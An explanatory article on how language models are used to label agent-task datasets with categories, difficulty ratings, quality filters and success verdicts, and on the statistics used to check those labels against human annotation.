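# Language models as labellers of agent tasks: how accurate their categories, difficulty ratings and grades are

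## What do language models label in agent datasets, and why are they used?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by clicking, typing or running commands. A chatbot answers a request with text, whereas an agent may open a file, run a command and use the result to choose its next action. The field has no agreed definition, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. A computer-use agent works through the screen, as a person does. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes it as receiving an instruction in ordinary language, reading the screen, moving a pointer, typing and delivering a result.

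Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring each one. A task consists of an instruction, the computer's starting state and, in most benchmarks, a check for success. *OSWorld* (2024), a desktop benchmark that much later work builds on, has 369 tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes each one as a saved copy of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that testers can reset), a goal, and a script that inspects the machine afterwards. The median task takes a person about two minutes in OSWorld and about 1.6 hours in its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which has 108 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a verified version of OSWorld and 20.6% of those in OSWorld 2.0.

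A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. It includes what appeared on the screen, what the agent did next, and any reasoning it wrote along the way. Trajectories can be long. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test for models that grade computer work, contains 166 hours of screen recordings that people made for it, and the median recording has 121 steps, each with a screenshot.

Before anyone can sort, filter or score tasks and trajectories, a person or a model has to label them with a category, a rating or a verdict. In agent datasets, the labeller is now very often a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. The term "GPT-class" covers all such models, including OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and run.

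### One task, four labels

An agent task might consist of a desktop folder of sixty photos with names like IMG_4127 and the instruction "Rename the photos in this folder by date." A dataset builder may want four different labels for this task.

The category label identifies the kind of task. Even this label requires a choice, since the files are images but the work is file management. Builders use categories to describe what a dataset contains and to report scores by group. The grouping can change how agents rank. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, ran a platform where users set desktop tasks and vote between two anonymous agents. They had GPT-4o sort 1,000 of the tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, checked the sorting by hand, and recomputed the ranking for each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in both, but the order below it changed, and UI-TARS-1.5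 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's.

Researchers also use categories to measure trends. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to sort about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent into nine kinds of work. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. That finding depends on how accurately the model sorted the sessions. In a partial check against automatic usage logs, more than 90% of the sessions that the model had put under creating or modifying code did show code changes.

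A quality label marks whether a task should be kept, repaired or discarded, and its main use is filtering. For example, an instruction to rename photos "by date" could mean the date someone took the photo or the date the file last changed. It also gives no format, and two photos from the same day cannot share a name. A success script that expects one particular format would fail an agent that did sensible work. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generated computer-use tasks by machine for training and had a panel of models from different families vote on each one. Every model received the instruction, the starting state, the finished state and the scoring script, and a task needed a majority to be kept. The vote removed roughly 3,100 tasks. A second filter removed a further 1,278 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 either could not solve or solved trivially. Together, the two filters cut about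 12% of the tasks that had passed earlier automatic checks, leaving 32,112.

The difficulty label is a rating of how hard the task is, usually easy, medium or hard. Builders use it to report scores by level and to choose training tasks. In CUA-Gym, the model under training attempts each task several times, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt at renaming the photos succeeds, or every attempt fails, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Wang and colleagues therefore required at least 40% of tasks to be hard, and 45% of the finished set is.

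An outcome label describes a trajectory, while the other three labels describe the task. Outcomes can be hard to determine. An agent may report that it has renamed all sixty photos, and the last screenshot may show a tidy list of dates, even though it used the wrong date for every file. A model that decides whether the agent succeeded is called a judge, and its verdicts serve as benchmark grades or determine which trajectories go into a training set. Builders rely on judges to different degrees. In *OSWorld 2.0*, scripts do most of the scoring, and model judgement contributes 11.53% of the total score. CUA-Gym scores its trial attempts once by script and once by a judge that looks at the final screenshot, and treats persistent disagreement as a sign of a problem with the task or its script. On live websites, scripts are rarely practical because every site stores its data differently, so a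 judge may be the only option.

### Complexity and difficulty

Much of what datasets call difficulty is complexity, a property of the task itself, such as the number of steps or applications it needs. Difficulty is how hard the task is for a stated group, and one can measure it by the time people take or the share of agents that fail.

Suppose that renaming the photos takes eight actions with the file manager's batch-rename function. CUA-Gym counts tasks of up to three actions as easy, those of three to ten as medium, and those that need long-range planning as hard, so the photo task is medium. It is also medium under the rule in *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, which sets the limit for easy at five steps or one minute of a user's time, and medium at about five to ten steps. *TabAgent* (2026) instead counts tools and applications. It labels a task easy if it needs no more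 than three tools in a single application, so the photo task would probably be easy. None of these rules requires anyone to have failed at a task. *TabAgent* applied its rule to 605 trajectories that were all successes, so any task it labels hard is one that the agent had already solved.

METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures the difficulty of a task by the time a human would need for it. Anthropic reports that, on this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. Agents tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but the relationship is loose. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Yet many tasks that people find easy were also hard for agents.

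A labeller that sees only the instruction can make a reasonable guess at how many steps a task takes. Predicting whether agents will fail is harder, partly because the answer changes whenever a better agent comes out, whereas a complexity label stays accurate as long as the software stays the same.

### Why models do the work

The most obvious reason to use language models as labellers is the volume of data. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 trajectories from just 21 public benchmarks. At five minutes each, which would be quick for a hundred steps of screenshots, a person would need about 29,000 hours, or about 14 working years, to read them all once.

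Some platforms also collect new tasks from users continuously, so an annotation team could never finish labelling them. Kovuru and Jannu object to fixed benchmarks because a task set frozen in one year measures that year's workload, and because released tasks leak into later models' training data. Collecting tasks continuously avoids some of this. Arena, which ranks agents based on public use, counted 160,480 agent tasks in one recent week. It published a breakdown by category (17.5% code writing, 10.8% research and lookup, and so on) but did not say how it assigned the categories.

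Using language models also saves experts' time. Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert needs hours to write one computer-use training task by hand, with its starting environment and scoring script. In *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents*, Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B the addresses of a million websites and asked it either to reject each site as unsuitable or to propose a realistic task for it. This took 14 hours on 16 graphics processors and produced one task for each of about 150,000 sites.

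They also found the models more accurate than the people they replaced. On 100 sites, half of them unsafe, Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 97% correctly as safe or unsafe, GPT-4o 95% and Llama 85%, against 75% for human annotators. When other workers tried out proposed tasks, 89% of Gemini's proved feasible, compared with 54% of those written by people. These gaps are striking, but the human baseline was weak. The annotators were not experts, made a single pass, and judged safety from the web address alone. On popular sites, human-written tasks were as feasible as the models'. The result supports using a model instead of a hurried annotator who doesn't know an obscure website, but it is little evidence of how models compare with careful annotators who know the software.

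Language models can label data that privacy constraints prevent people from reading. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls (single actions by agents) for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. The calls came from customers' traffic, so the researchers couldn't inspect the data by hand, which also makes the labels harder to check.

### Two precedents from 2023

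Language models were labelling datasets before the current wave of agents. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label 94,145 samples from ShareGPT, a collection of user-uploaded chats. For each sample, GPT-4 named the subject, wrote a one-sentence summary and named the type of task. This took around ten days under the rate limits of the time. Because GPT-4 was free to invent its labels, it produced 13,783 task types, and the researchers had to merge near-duplicates such as "cooking tips" and "cooking advice". Three graduate students checked 100 samples and marked none of them incorrect, though some were only partly correct. The samples were conversations, with no actions to judge, but agent datasets still divide the work in the same way. The model labels everything and people check a small sample, which in this study was about one in a thousand.

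The other precedent is *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which used 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Each task was rated on whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs by at least half without loss of quality. GPT-4 rated every task, and human annotators rated a subset of the tasks and the database's more general list of work activities. Ju (2026) took a similar approach in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, using a model to classify 13,417 O\*NET tasks by whether they require coordination between workers. Ju had checked the model against his own labels and found close agreement, but on a separate set of business workflows, so it is unclear how well the agreement carries over to O\*NET.

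### Repeatable and valid

A label is reliable if it comes out the same when the labeller repeats the work or another labeller does it. It is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. If a model rates the photo task as hard on every run because it involves sixty files, its label is reliable across runs. The label is still invalid if the batch-rename function does the job in eight clicks and every agent manages it.

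A model's consistency with itself can overstate its agreement with people, by an amount that depends on the question. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues ran GPT-4 with two versions of their rubric. On whether a language model alone would halve the time a task takes, the two sets of labels agreed in 91.1% of cases, while GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 80.8%. On the broadest measure, which also counts software built around the model, the figures were 82.4% and 82.1%.

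Agreement with people also doesn't establish that labels are valid. The human raters in that study knew language models well but did not represent the range of occupations they were rating, and Eloundou and colleagues declined to treat any of their sources as the definitive truth. Some labels for agent tasks, though, can be checked against facts. The file names on disk show whether the agent renamed the photos correctly, once someone has decided which date was meant. Difficulty ratings can be compared with timings and failure rates, and a competent person can try a task to see whether it is possible. But whether renaming photos counts as file management or image work depends on the definitions the dataset's builders wrote.

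## How does a model turn a task description into a label?

To get a category from a language model, a dataset builder has to decide what text to give it and which answers count as valid. In the simplest setup, the model receives a task description, such as "Rename the photos in this folder by date", with a list of categories, and the only valid answer is an item from the list. Builders can also let the model invent a category, group similar tasks computationally and then name the groups, or train a separate classifier on labels that people have assigned. The choice affects where errors arise and how the labels can be used.

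### Choosing from a fixed list

The builder writes the categories and puts them in the prompt (the text given to the model), ideally with a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. A program can then reject any answer that is not on the list, which catches misspelled and invented categories but not wrong ones. Without a rule about image files, for instance, the model has to guess where the photo task belongs. If the list has no "other" option, the model also has to misfile any task that fits none of the categories.

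*One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an unusually detailed list of categories for software engineering tasks, in which an agent changes the code of an existing project. Its system, SWE Labeler, assigns each task one of 26 task types, such as bug fix, feature or packaging, and one of 21 domains, such as web back ends or games. These divide into 119 narrower task types and 108 narrower domains. The system also rates the scope of the change, the reasoning it needs and the time it should take, each on four levels.

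Each narrower label has a source, a working definition, a list of signs to look for, and rules for telling it apart from similar labels. For example, "logic error" is defined as a wrong condition, calculation or comparison, based on a public catalogue of software weaknesses. A mistake at an index boundary is labelled "off by one" instead. The rules for separating similar labels are probably the most useful part, because a model could easily confuse two kinds of bug, though it is unlikely to confuse a bug fix with a diagram.

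For tasks taken from GitHub, the labelling model receives the project's name and description, the problem statement, and excerpts from the reference solution and its tests. The agent that later attempts the task does not receive the solution. Including the solution helps because a complaint that an export crashes may not be enough to identify the kind of bug, while the fix usually is. But it also makes the label depend on one developer's solution. A different fix that worked equally well might change more files, and the scope rating would then be wrong for it.

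The model labels a task in two rounds. It first picks the broad task type and domain, and then picks one to three narrower labels from those beneath its choice, or "unspecified" if the evidence supports none of them. On average, it then has to consider only four or five narrower task types instead of 119. However, it cannot recover from a wrong first choice. If it files a bug fix under "enhancement", no bug label is available in the second round. A program checks that the narrower label belongs to the broad one, but it would not catch a case where both labels are wrong but consistent with each other.

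### Letting the model write the label

Trabucco and colleagues took the opposite approach in InSTA, their pipeline for generating web tasks. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only a website's address and the task, and told it to write a category of three words or fewer. In the prompt's one example, a search on google.com for a mashed potato recipe could be labelled "recipe search". They set the temperature, which controls how much the model's wording varies, to 0.5 in the hope of more consistent names. Nothing else kept the names consistent across tasks, because the prompt did not list the categories the model had already used.

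The model produced 8,694 categories for 146,746 tasks, or 16.9 tasks per category on average. The 12 largest categories each had more than 1,600 tasks, while 7,741 categories (89%) had fewer than the average. Some of these small categories must reflect the variety of the web, but some may be the same category under different names. Even among the largest categories, "article search" and "news search" overlap, since a request for a news article could go in either.

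Trabucco and colleagues accepted this overlap because they wanted the categories for comparing success rates, and they compared only categories with at least 100 tasks. This is reasonable, because if an agent succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is √(0.25/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 tasks and 12 for 17 tasks. The compared categories are therefore large enough to support findings such as the agent's poor results on product comparison, which requires it to remember several products at once. Counting the tasks that involve recipes, however, would require first finding every name the model gave to recipe tasks.

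The usual remedy is to merge similar labels, as Ouyang and colleagues did with the task types that GPT-4 invented. Trabucco and colleagues do not report a merging step. Merging can also introduce errors. A program that matches spellings would not group "recipe search" with "cooking instructions". A program that matches meanings needs a similarity threshold, and a loose one might combine "product comparison" with "product lookup", which would hide the agent's particular trouble with comparisons. A bad merge does more damage than a bad label because it can misplace hundreds of tasks at once.

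### Clustering first, naming afterwards

A builder who doesn't know what categories to expect can let the data suggest them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot without having staff read the conversations. It works in five steps:

1. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, reads each conversation and answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" It has to answer in English, in at most two sentences, and leave out names.
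2. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance between the summaries and their centres.
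4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from a cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a description and a name that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.
5. Clio embeds the cluster names, collects them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. It repeats this until the top level is small enough to browse.

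Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, nearly all of it for the summaries. The fifth step can also merge free-form labels, since it turns thousands of model-written names into a few broad ones.

Only the format of the names is constrained, and errors can enter at each step. Anything the summary leaves out is lost to the later steps. In a manual check, long conversations with several requests caused most of the bad summaries. The builder chooses k, the number of clusters, and k-means returns that many whether or not the data contains natural groups. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuum with no clear gaps, so some of the boundaries between clusters are bound to be arbitrary. A name can also fit most of a cluster but not all of it. When Tamkin and colleagues reviewed their clusters, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster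 did not clearly belong there.

Clio sorted 19,476 synthetic conversations into 20 topics with 94% accuracy, but the researchers supplied the topics, and Clio only had to match its own clusters to them. The 94% therefore doesn't measure how well Clio discovers good categories, which is harder than assigning tasks to them. When Clio formed the broad categories itself, it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered troubleshooting technology.

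Clio also deletes small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives the example of deleting clusters with fewer than 50 chats. This makes sense for customer data, but it would remove the rare tasks that someone needs to see when checking whether a benchmark covers unusual work.

### Training a classifier on human labels

In the fourth method, people label a sample of tasks and a program learns to reproduce their choices. A simple classifier learns a set of weights w_k and a constant b_k for each category k. Given a task's embedding x, it scores each category as s_k = w_k · x + b_k and converts the scores into probabilities with p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j), where the sum runs over all the categories. The embedding is the classifier's only information about the task, and it can assign only categories that appear in its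 training sample. A builder can instead fine-tune a language model, which takes the task's full text as input, by continuing its training on the labelled examples.

A classifier of this kind learns the annotators' mistakes along with their judgement. It also needs enough examples of every category. If one task in 200 involves renaming files, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five such tasks. The classifier's accuracy can fall when new tasks differ from the sample. If the codebook changes, annotators have to label the sample again, whereas a builder using a prompt only has to edit the prompt.

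One practical advantage of the method is that it requires human labels, so the builder can hold some back and measure how often the classifier matches them. A builder who prompts a model can label an entire dataset without collecting any human labels to check against.

### Three sets of labels in Computer Agent Arena

Computer Agent Arena is a platform where users vote between two desktop agents. Wang and colleagues labelled the users' tasks by their similarity to OSWorld's tasks, by whether they were open-ended, and by topic. The final dataset has 2,201 votes from 1,058 people.

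For the comparison with OSWorld, a model received one user task and a set of OSWorld tasks. It had to answer 1 if the task was very similar to some of them and 2 if it was different, with no explanation. The model labelled 207 of 1,000 tasks as similar ("in-domain") and 793 as different. The answer format is strict, but the question is vague. Renaming photos by date might resemble an OSWorld task in its actions, application or subject, and the prompt did not specify which of these counts. The word "very" probably pushed borderline tasks into the second group. Wang and colleagues describe that group as "diverse / open-ended" in their results table, although the model was not asked about open-endedness in this prompt.

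It is also unclear which model assigned the labels, because Wang and colleagues name GPT-4o in the body of the paper and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in the appendix. They do not report how many labels they changed in their manual check, or how often the checkers agreed with the model. In the appendix, they attribute the counts of 207 and 793 to GPT-4o-mini's classification, so these counts may predate the manual check.

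The split supports the modest claim that most of these users' tasks did not closely resemble OSWorld's. Even if every label is right, it gives weaker support to the claim that rankings differ between the two groups. Wang and colleagues calculated that 1,661 votes would give them about a 90% chance of detecting a 50-point difference on their rating scale. If each task contributed one vote, the in-domain group has an eighth of that number.

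To detect open-ended tasks, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini five criteria, such as having several valid solutions or approaches, needing creative judgement, and having an outcome that a simple rule cannot check. The model returned true or false, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short explanation, and the researchers counted only the true or false answers. The prompt did not specify whether a task had to meet all five criteria or just one. This makes a large difference, because almost any desktop task allows several approaches. For example, a person could rename photos in the file manager or with a typed command and get the same result.

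Wang and colleagues ran this prompt on tasks from their platform and from three benchmarks, and concluded that their users' tasks were more often open-ended. Using the same prompt makes the comparison fairer, since a model that labels too many tasks open-ended will inflate all four results. But the platform's instructions are shorter, at about 17 words on average, and the model may have treated missing detail as open-endedness. The photo task, for example, doesn't say which date to use, but a simple rule could check the result once the user had specified it. The results are also hard to compare because the chart plots the number of open-ended tasks, while the method section describes a share, and the benchmarks differ in size.

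Wang and colleagues used clustering and human review, rather than a language model, to choose their topic categories. They followed Clio in outline, but embedded the users' instructions without summarising them first. They compressed the embeddings, grouped them with k-means, and chose the number of clusters at the point where adding more brought little improvement. They then joined neighbouring clusters into a hierarchy, and people reviewed and named the final clusters.

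Skipping the summaries seems to have produced overlapping clusters. The smaller ones include "Online Shopping Assistance", "VLC Media Player Assistance" and "Multilingual Online Actions", which group tasks by activity, application and language respectively. A request in Spanish for the price of a laptop could belong in the shopping cluster or the multilingual one. Clio's summaries are all in English, which removes most of the influence of language before clustering.

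The paper refers to six categories but lists five: information retrieval (42.2% of tasks), content creation (31.1%), technical and domain-specific tasks (11.7%), operating-system operations (8.2%) and interface navigation (6.9%). A sixth, "Miscellaneous", appears only in a chart of ratings by category, but the other five account for all the tasks. The photo task should fall under operating-system operations, which explicitly include renaming files, but the word "photos" might place its embedding closer to requests for image editing.

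These boundaries affect a score that Wang and colleagues calculate to show how well an agent generalises:

GenScore = H × max(0, 1 − s/m) × (lowest rate / m)

Here m is the agent's average success rate across the categories, s is the standard deviation of those rates, and H is their harmonic mean, which low values pull down. An agent that succeeds on 54% of tasks in each of five categories scores 0.54. An agent that succeeds on 60% in four categories and 30% in the fifth has the same average but scores only 0.22. One weak category can therefore cut the score by more than half, even if it contains few tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part in 507 votes, which implies only about 35 interface navigation tasks, so a few misplaced tasks could noticeably change its score. Across nine agents, GenScore has a correlation of 0.949 with the platform's main rating. This is little evidence that the categories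 are right, because an agent that succeeds more often tends to do better on both measures however the tasks are grouped.

Wang and colleagues report good agreement between people on whether an agent succeeded. Three annotators independently judged 100 trajectories, and their verdicts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The paper gives no agreement figure for similarity to OSWorld, open-endedness or topic.

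### Comparing datasets and training on categories

A fixed list of categories lets researchers compare datasets. Zhao and colleagues applied SWE Labeler to 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real programming issues.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Bug fixes | Most common domain | Typical scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 87.0% | Web back ends (46.4%) | Single file (86.2%) |
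| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 47.3% | Deployment and infrastructure (33.2%) | Several modules (59.2%) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 89.3% | Language runtimes (24.7%) | Single file (66.0%) |

The gap between 87% and 47% bug fixes would remain despite a fair number of labelling errors, provided that the model makes similar errors on each benchmark. Computer Agent Arena's categories are harder to use to compare datasets, because they came from its own users' tasks, and clustering a second dataset would produce different groups. InSTA's categories could at best support a comparison of the names that both datasets share. But a fixed list includes only the kinds of work its builders thought of. SWE Labeler would put a new kind of work under "other" or the nearest existing label, while clustering might give it a group of its own.

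Zhao and colleagues also used their labels for training. They used a fixed rule to sort 18 of the 21 domains into three groups: services, data and security; user-facing applications; and systems and tools. They trained a specialist model on each group, then trained a single model to imitate all three. The labels do not have to be exact for this purpose, because a mislabelled task goes to the wrong specialist only if the correct and assigned domains are in different groups.

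The combined model solved 58.0% of 618 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 55.5% for a model trained on all the training tasks together and 52.6% for the starting model. The gain over joint training suggests that the grouping was useful, but it is indirect evidence that the labels are accurate, because the specialists also had extra rounds of training on their own successful attempts. When Zhao and colleagues used the labels only to balance the three groups in one shared training run, the model solved 55.3%, about the same as without balancing, although it had trained on less than a quarter as many distinct tasks.

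## How is a model's label checked against human annotation?

Dataset builders check a model's labels by comparing them with labels that people have given to the same tasks. The comparison gives a usable estimate of how often the model is wrong if two people label the tasks from scratch and then discuss their differences, but not if one person skims the model's labels and objects to none. A paper can describe either process as human validation.

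### From codebook to score

A sound check starts with two people testing the codebook. They label perhaps ten pilot tasks, compare their answers, and rewrite any definitions they read differently. For the photo-renaming task, they might add a rule that the category depends on what the agent does, not the type of file it handles. They then label a fresh random sample without seeing each other's answers or the model's, and the builder measures how often they agree. The builder leaves the pilot tasks out of that figure because the two people have already discussed them and reached agreement. Finally, they discuss each remaining disagreement and settle on a gold label. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) did this for records of coding-agent sessions.

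The result of the check depends on who the human annotators are. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students and one experienced linguist classify sentences from TED talks by whether they express a feeling, judge a person or appraise a thing. The students did not reach high agreement, even after practising in class for a semester. The models' labels came closest to the experienced linguist's, so a check against the students alone would have made the models look worse than they were. But only one experienced linguist took part, so it is unclear how closely a second expert would have agreed. For agent tasks, the equivalent expert is someone who regularly uses the software.

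The builder then divides the gold labels into two parts, tunes the prompt on one and scores the model on the other. Using separate labels prevents the choice of prompt from inflating the score. Suppose a builder tries ten prompts that are all 80% accurate and make independent errors. On 100 tasks, each prompt's score varies by about 4 percentage points, and the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. Real prompts share many of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it always favours the model. Running the final prompt several times also helps, because model judges can give the same text different scores on different runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this inconsistency across several text-generation tasks.

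### Why reviewers should not see the model's label first

Reviewing a model's label is easier than labelling the task from scratch, but a reviewer can easily accept a label that is plausible and wrong. If a model labels 80 of 100 tasks correctly and the reviewer misses half of its 20 errors, the measured accuracy is 90%.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how a model's suggestions affect human annotation. In the study, 410 crowd workers marked which themes from a codebook applied to excerpts from community conversations. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either as text or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition. The workers adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers used these assisted labels as the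 gold standard, the models' measured performance also rose significantly.

The suggestions didn't save time either. On the main dataset, workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 78 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions as text, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain some of the difference. Workers with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers. Schroeder and colleagues' themes were subjective, as borderline categories and difficulty ratings also seem to be. The effect is probably weaker for a more factual question, such as whether a task involves a spreadsheet.

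The model's labels are still useful after people have given their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about what a text reveals of its speaker, showed annotators the model's output only after their first judgement. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. In several, the model was right and the annotators had missed a clue, such as a remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests a vegetarian speaker.

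However, if an expert reviews only the disagreements, corrections to the gold labels can raise the model's measured accuracy but never lower it, because the expert never sees cases where the person and the model made the same mistake. Having the expert also review a random sample of the agreed cases would show how common these shared mistakes are.

### Why a sample of positive labels misses cases

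Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are impossible to complete. A model flags 60 tasks as impossible and is right about 54 of them. Reviewers who check only the flagged tasks will find that 90% of the flags are correct. They won't see the 46 impossible tasks still in the dataset, so they may conclude that the filter works well.

The 90% is the model's precision, the share of its positive labels that are right. Its recall, the share of actual positives that it finds, is only 54%. Imamovic and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar pattern in practice. ChatGPT was usually right when it marked a word as evaluative, but it missed a number of evaluative words.

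To estimate recall, reviewers have to check tasks the model did not flag, which takes a lot of work if positives are rare. In a random sample of 100 unflagged tasks, reviewers would find about five impossible ones, and that count is compatible with a true rate of 2% to 11%. At those rates, the model would have missed between 20 and 105 tasks, so its recall could be anywhere from 34% to 73%. A builder who needs a tighter estimate can sample more heavily from tasks the model marked as doubtful, then weight each group by its share of the dataset.

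### Measures for categories

Accuracy is the share of all labels that match the gold label. In the example it is 94.8%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a model that flagged nothing would score 90%. F1 combines precision P and recall R in a single number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 0.68 in this example. It is low if either precision or recall is low, and it ignores tasks that neither the model nor the gold labels flag, so a large majority of ordinary tasks cannot inflate it. With many categories, a builder can average the F1 scores of the categories, which gives a rare category as much weight as a common one.

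Precision and recall assume that one side is correct. Between two human labellers neither is the authority, and the question is how much more often they agree than they would by luck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for Cohen's kappa as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. To get p_e, one multiplies the two labellers' shares for each category and adds up the products.

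Suppose two people sort tasks into "easy" and "hard". Each calls 80% of the tasks easy, and they agree on 85%. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would both say "easy" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of tasks and "hard" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a chance agreement of 68%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. If each had called half the tasks easy, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the share of each label.

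Cohen's kappa is for two fixed labellers who both label every task. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, and the individuals can change from task to task as long as their number stays the same. Krippendorff's alpha covers nearly every other arrangement, including missing labels:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels of the same task, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The user chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually the squared difference.

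Researchers often judge these figures by the Landis–Koch scale, which calls a kappa above 0.41 "moderate" and one above 0.61 "substantial". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, objects that the scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI evaluation. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. The alpha of 0.78 for human success verdicts in Computer Agent Arena would meet the first two thresholds. These thresholds are also conventions, but they are at least stricter where errors have worse consequences.

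Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic, which leaves readers nothing to compare with a threshold. Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the survey doesn't show how common the omission is across the field.

### Measures for ratings

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes it a poor fit for difficulty levels. Rating an easy task "hard" is a worse error than rating it "medium". Weighted kappa charges a penalty that grows with the distance:

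κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij o_ij / Σ w_ij e_ij

Here o_ij is the share of tasks that the first labeller puts in level i and the second puts in level j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. The penalty w_ij could be 0 when the labellers agree, 1 when they choose neighbouring levels and 2 when one chooses easy and the other hard.

Suppose two labellers each use the three levels equally often and agree on 70% of tasks. Their unweighted kappa is 0.55, whichever levels they disagree on. Their weighted kappa is 0.66 if all the disagreements are between neighbouring levels, and about 0.33 if they are all between easy and hard.

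For continuous ratings, such as estimates of the minutes a task takes, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between tasks:

ICC = σ²_task / (σ²_task + σ²_labeller + σ²_error)

The middle term in the denominator accounts for some labellers giving higher ratings overall than others. Some versions of the ICC leave it out and measure only whether labellers are consistent, so a paper should state which version it used.

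Spearman correlation ignores the ratings' size and compares only their order. If no two tasks tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a task's two ranks and n is the number of tasks. Suppose one person estimates that three tasks take 20, 40 and 60 minutes, and another says 50, 70 and 90. They rank the tasks identically, so their Spearman correlation is 1, but their ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.47. Real ratings show the same gap: the two people who scored the success of coding sessions for SWE-chat had a Spearman correlation of 0.757 and an ICC of 0.503. Spearman is the right measure for a builder who wants to pick out the hardest fifth of a dataset. It is the wrong one for a builder who reports that the average task takes an hour.

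The choice for other designs follows from the type of label and the number of labellers. These recommendations are largely Caban's:

| Type of label | Two fixed labellers | Three or more, same number per task | Missing labels or varying numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered levels | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha | Ordinal alpha | Ordinal alpha |
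| Continuous ratings | ICC | Interval alpha | Interval alpha |

### How many labels to check

A score from a sample has a margin of error, which papers often leave out. If reviewers check n random labels and find a share p correct, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 90 of 100 labels are right, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%. A second model that got 86 of 100 right might well be just as good. If 360 of 400 labels are right, the interval narrows to between 87% and 93%, so checking four times as many labels roughly halves its width.

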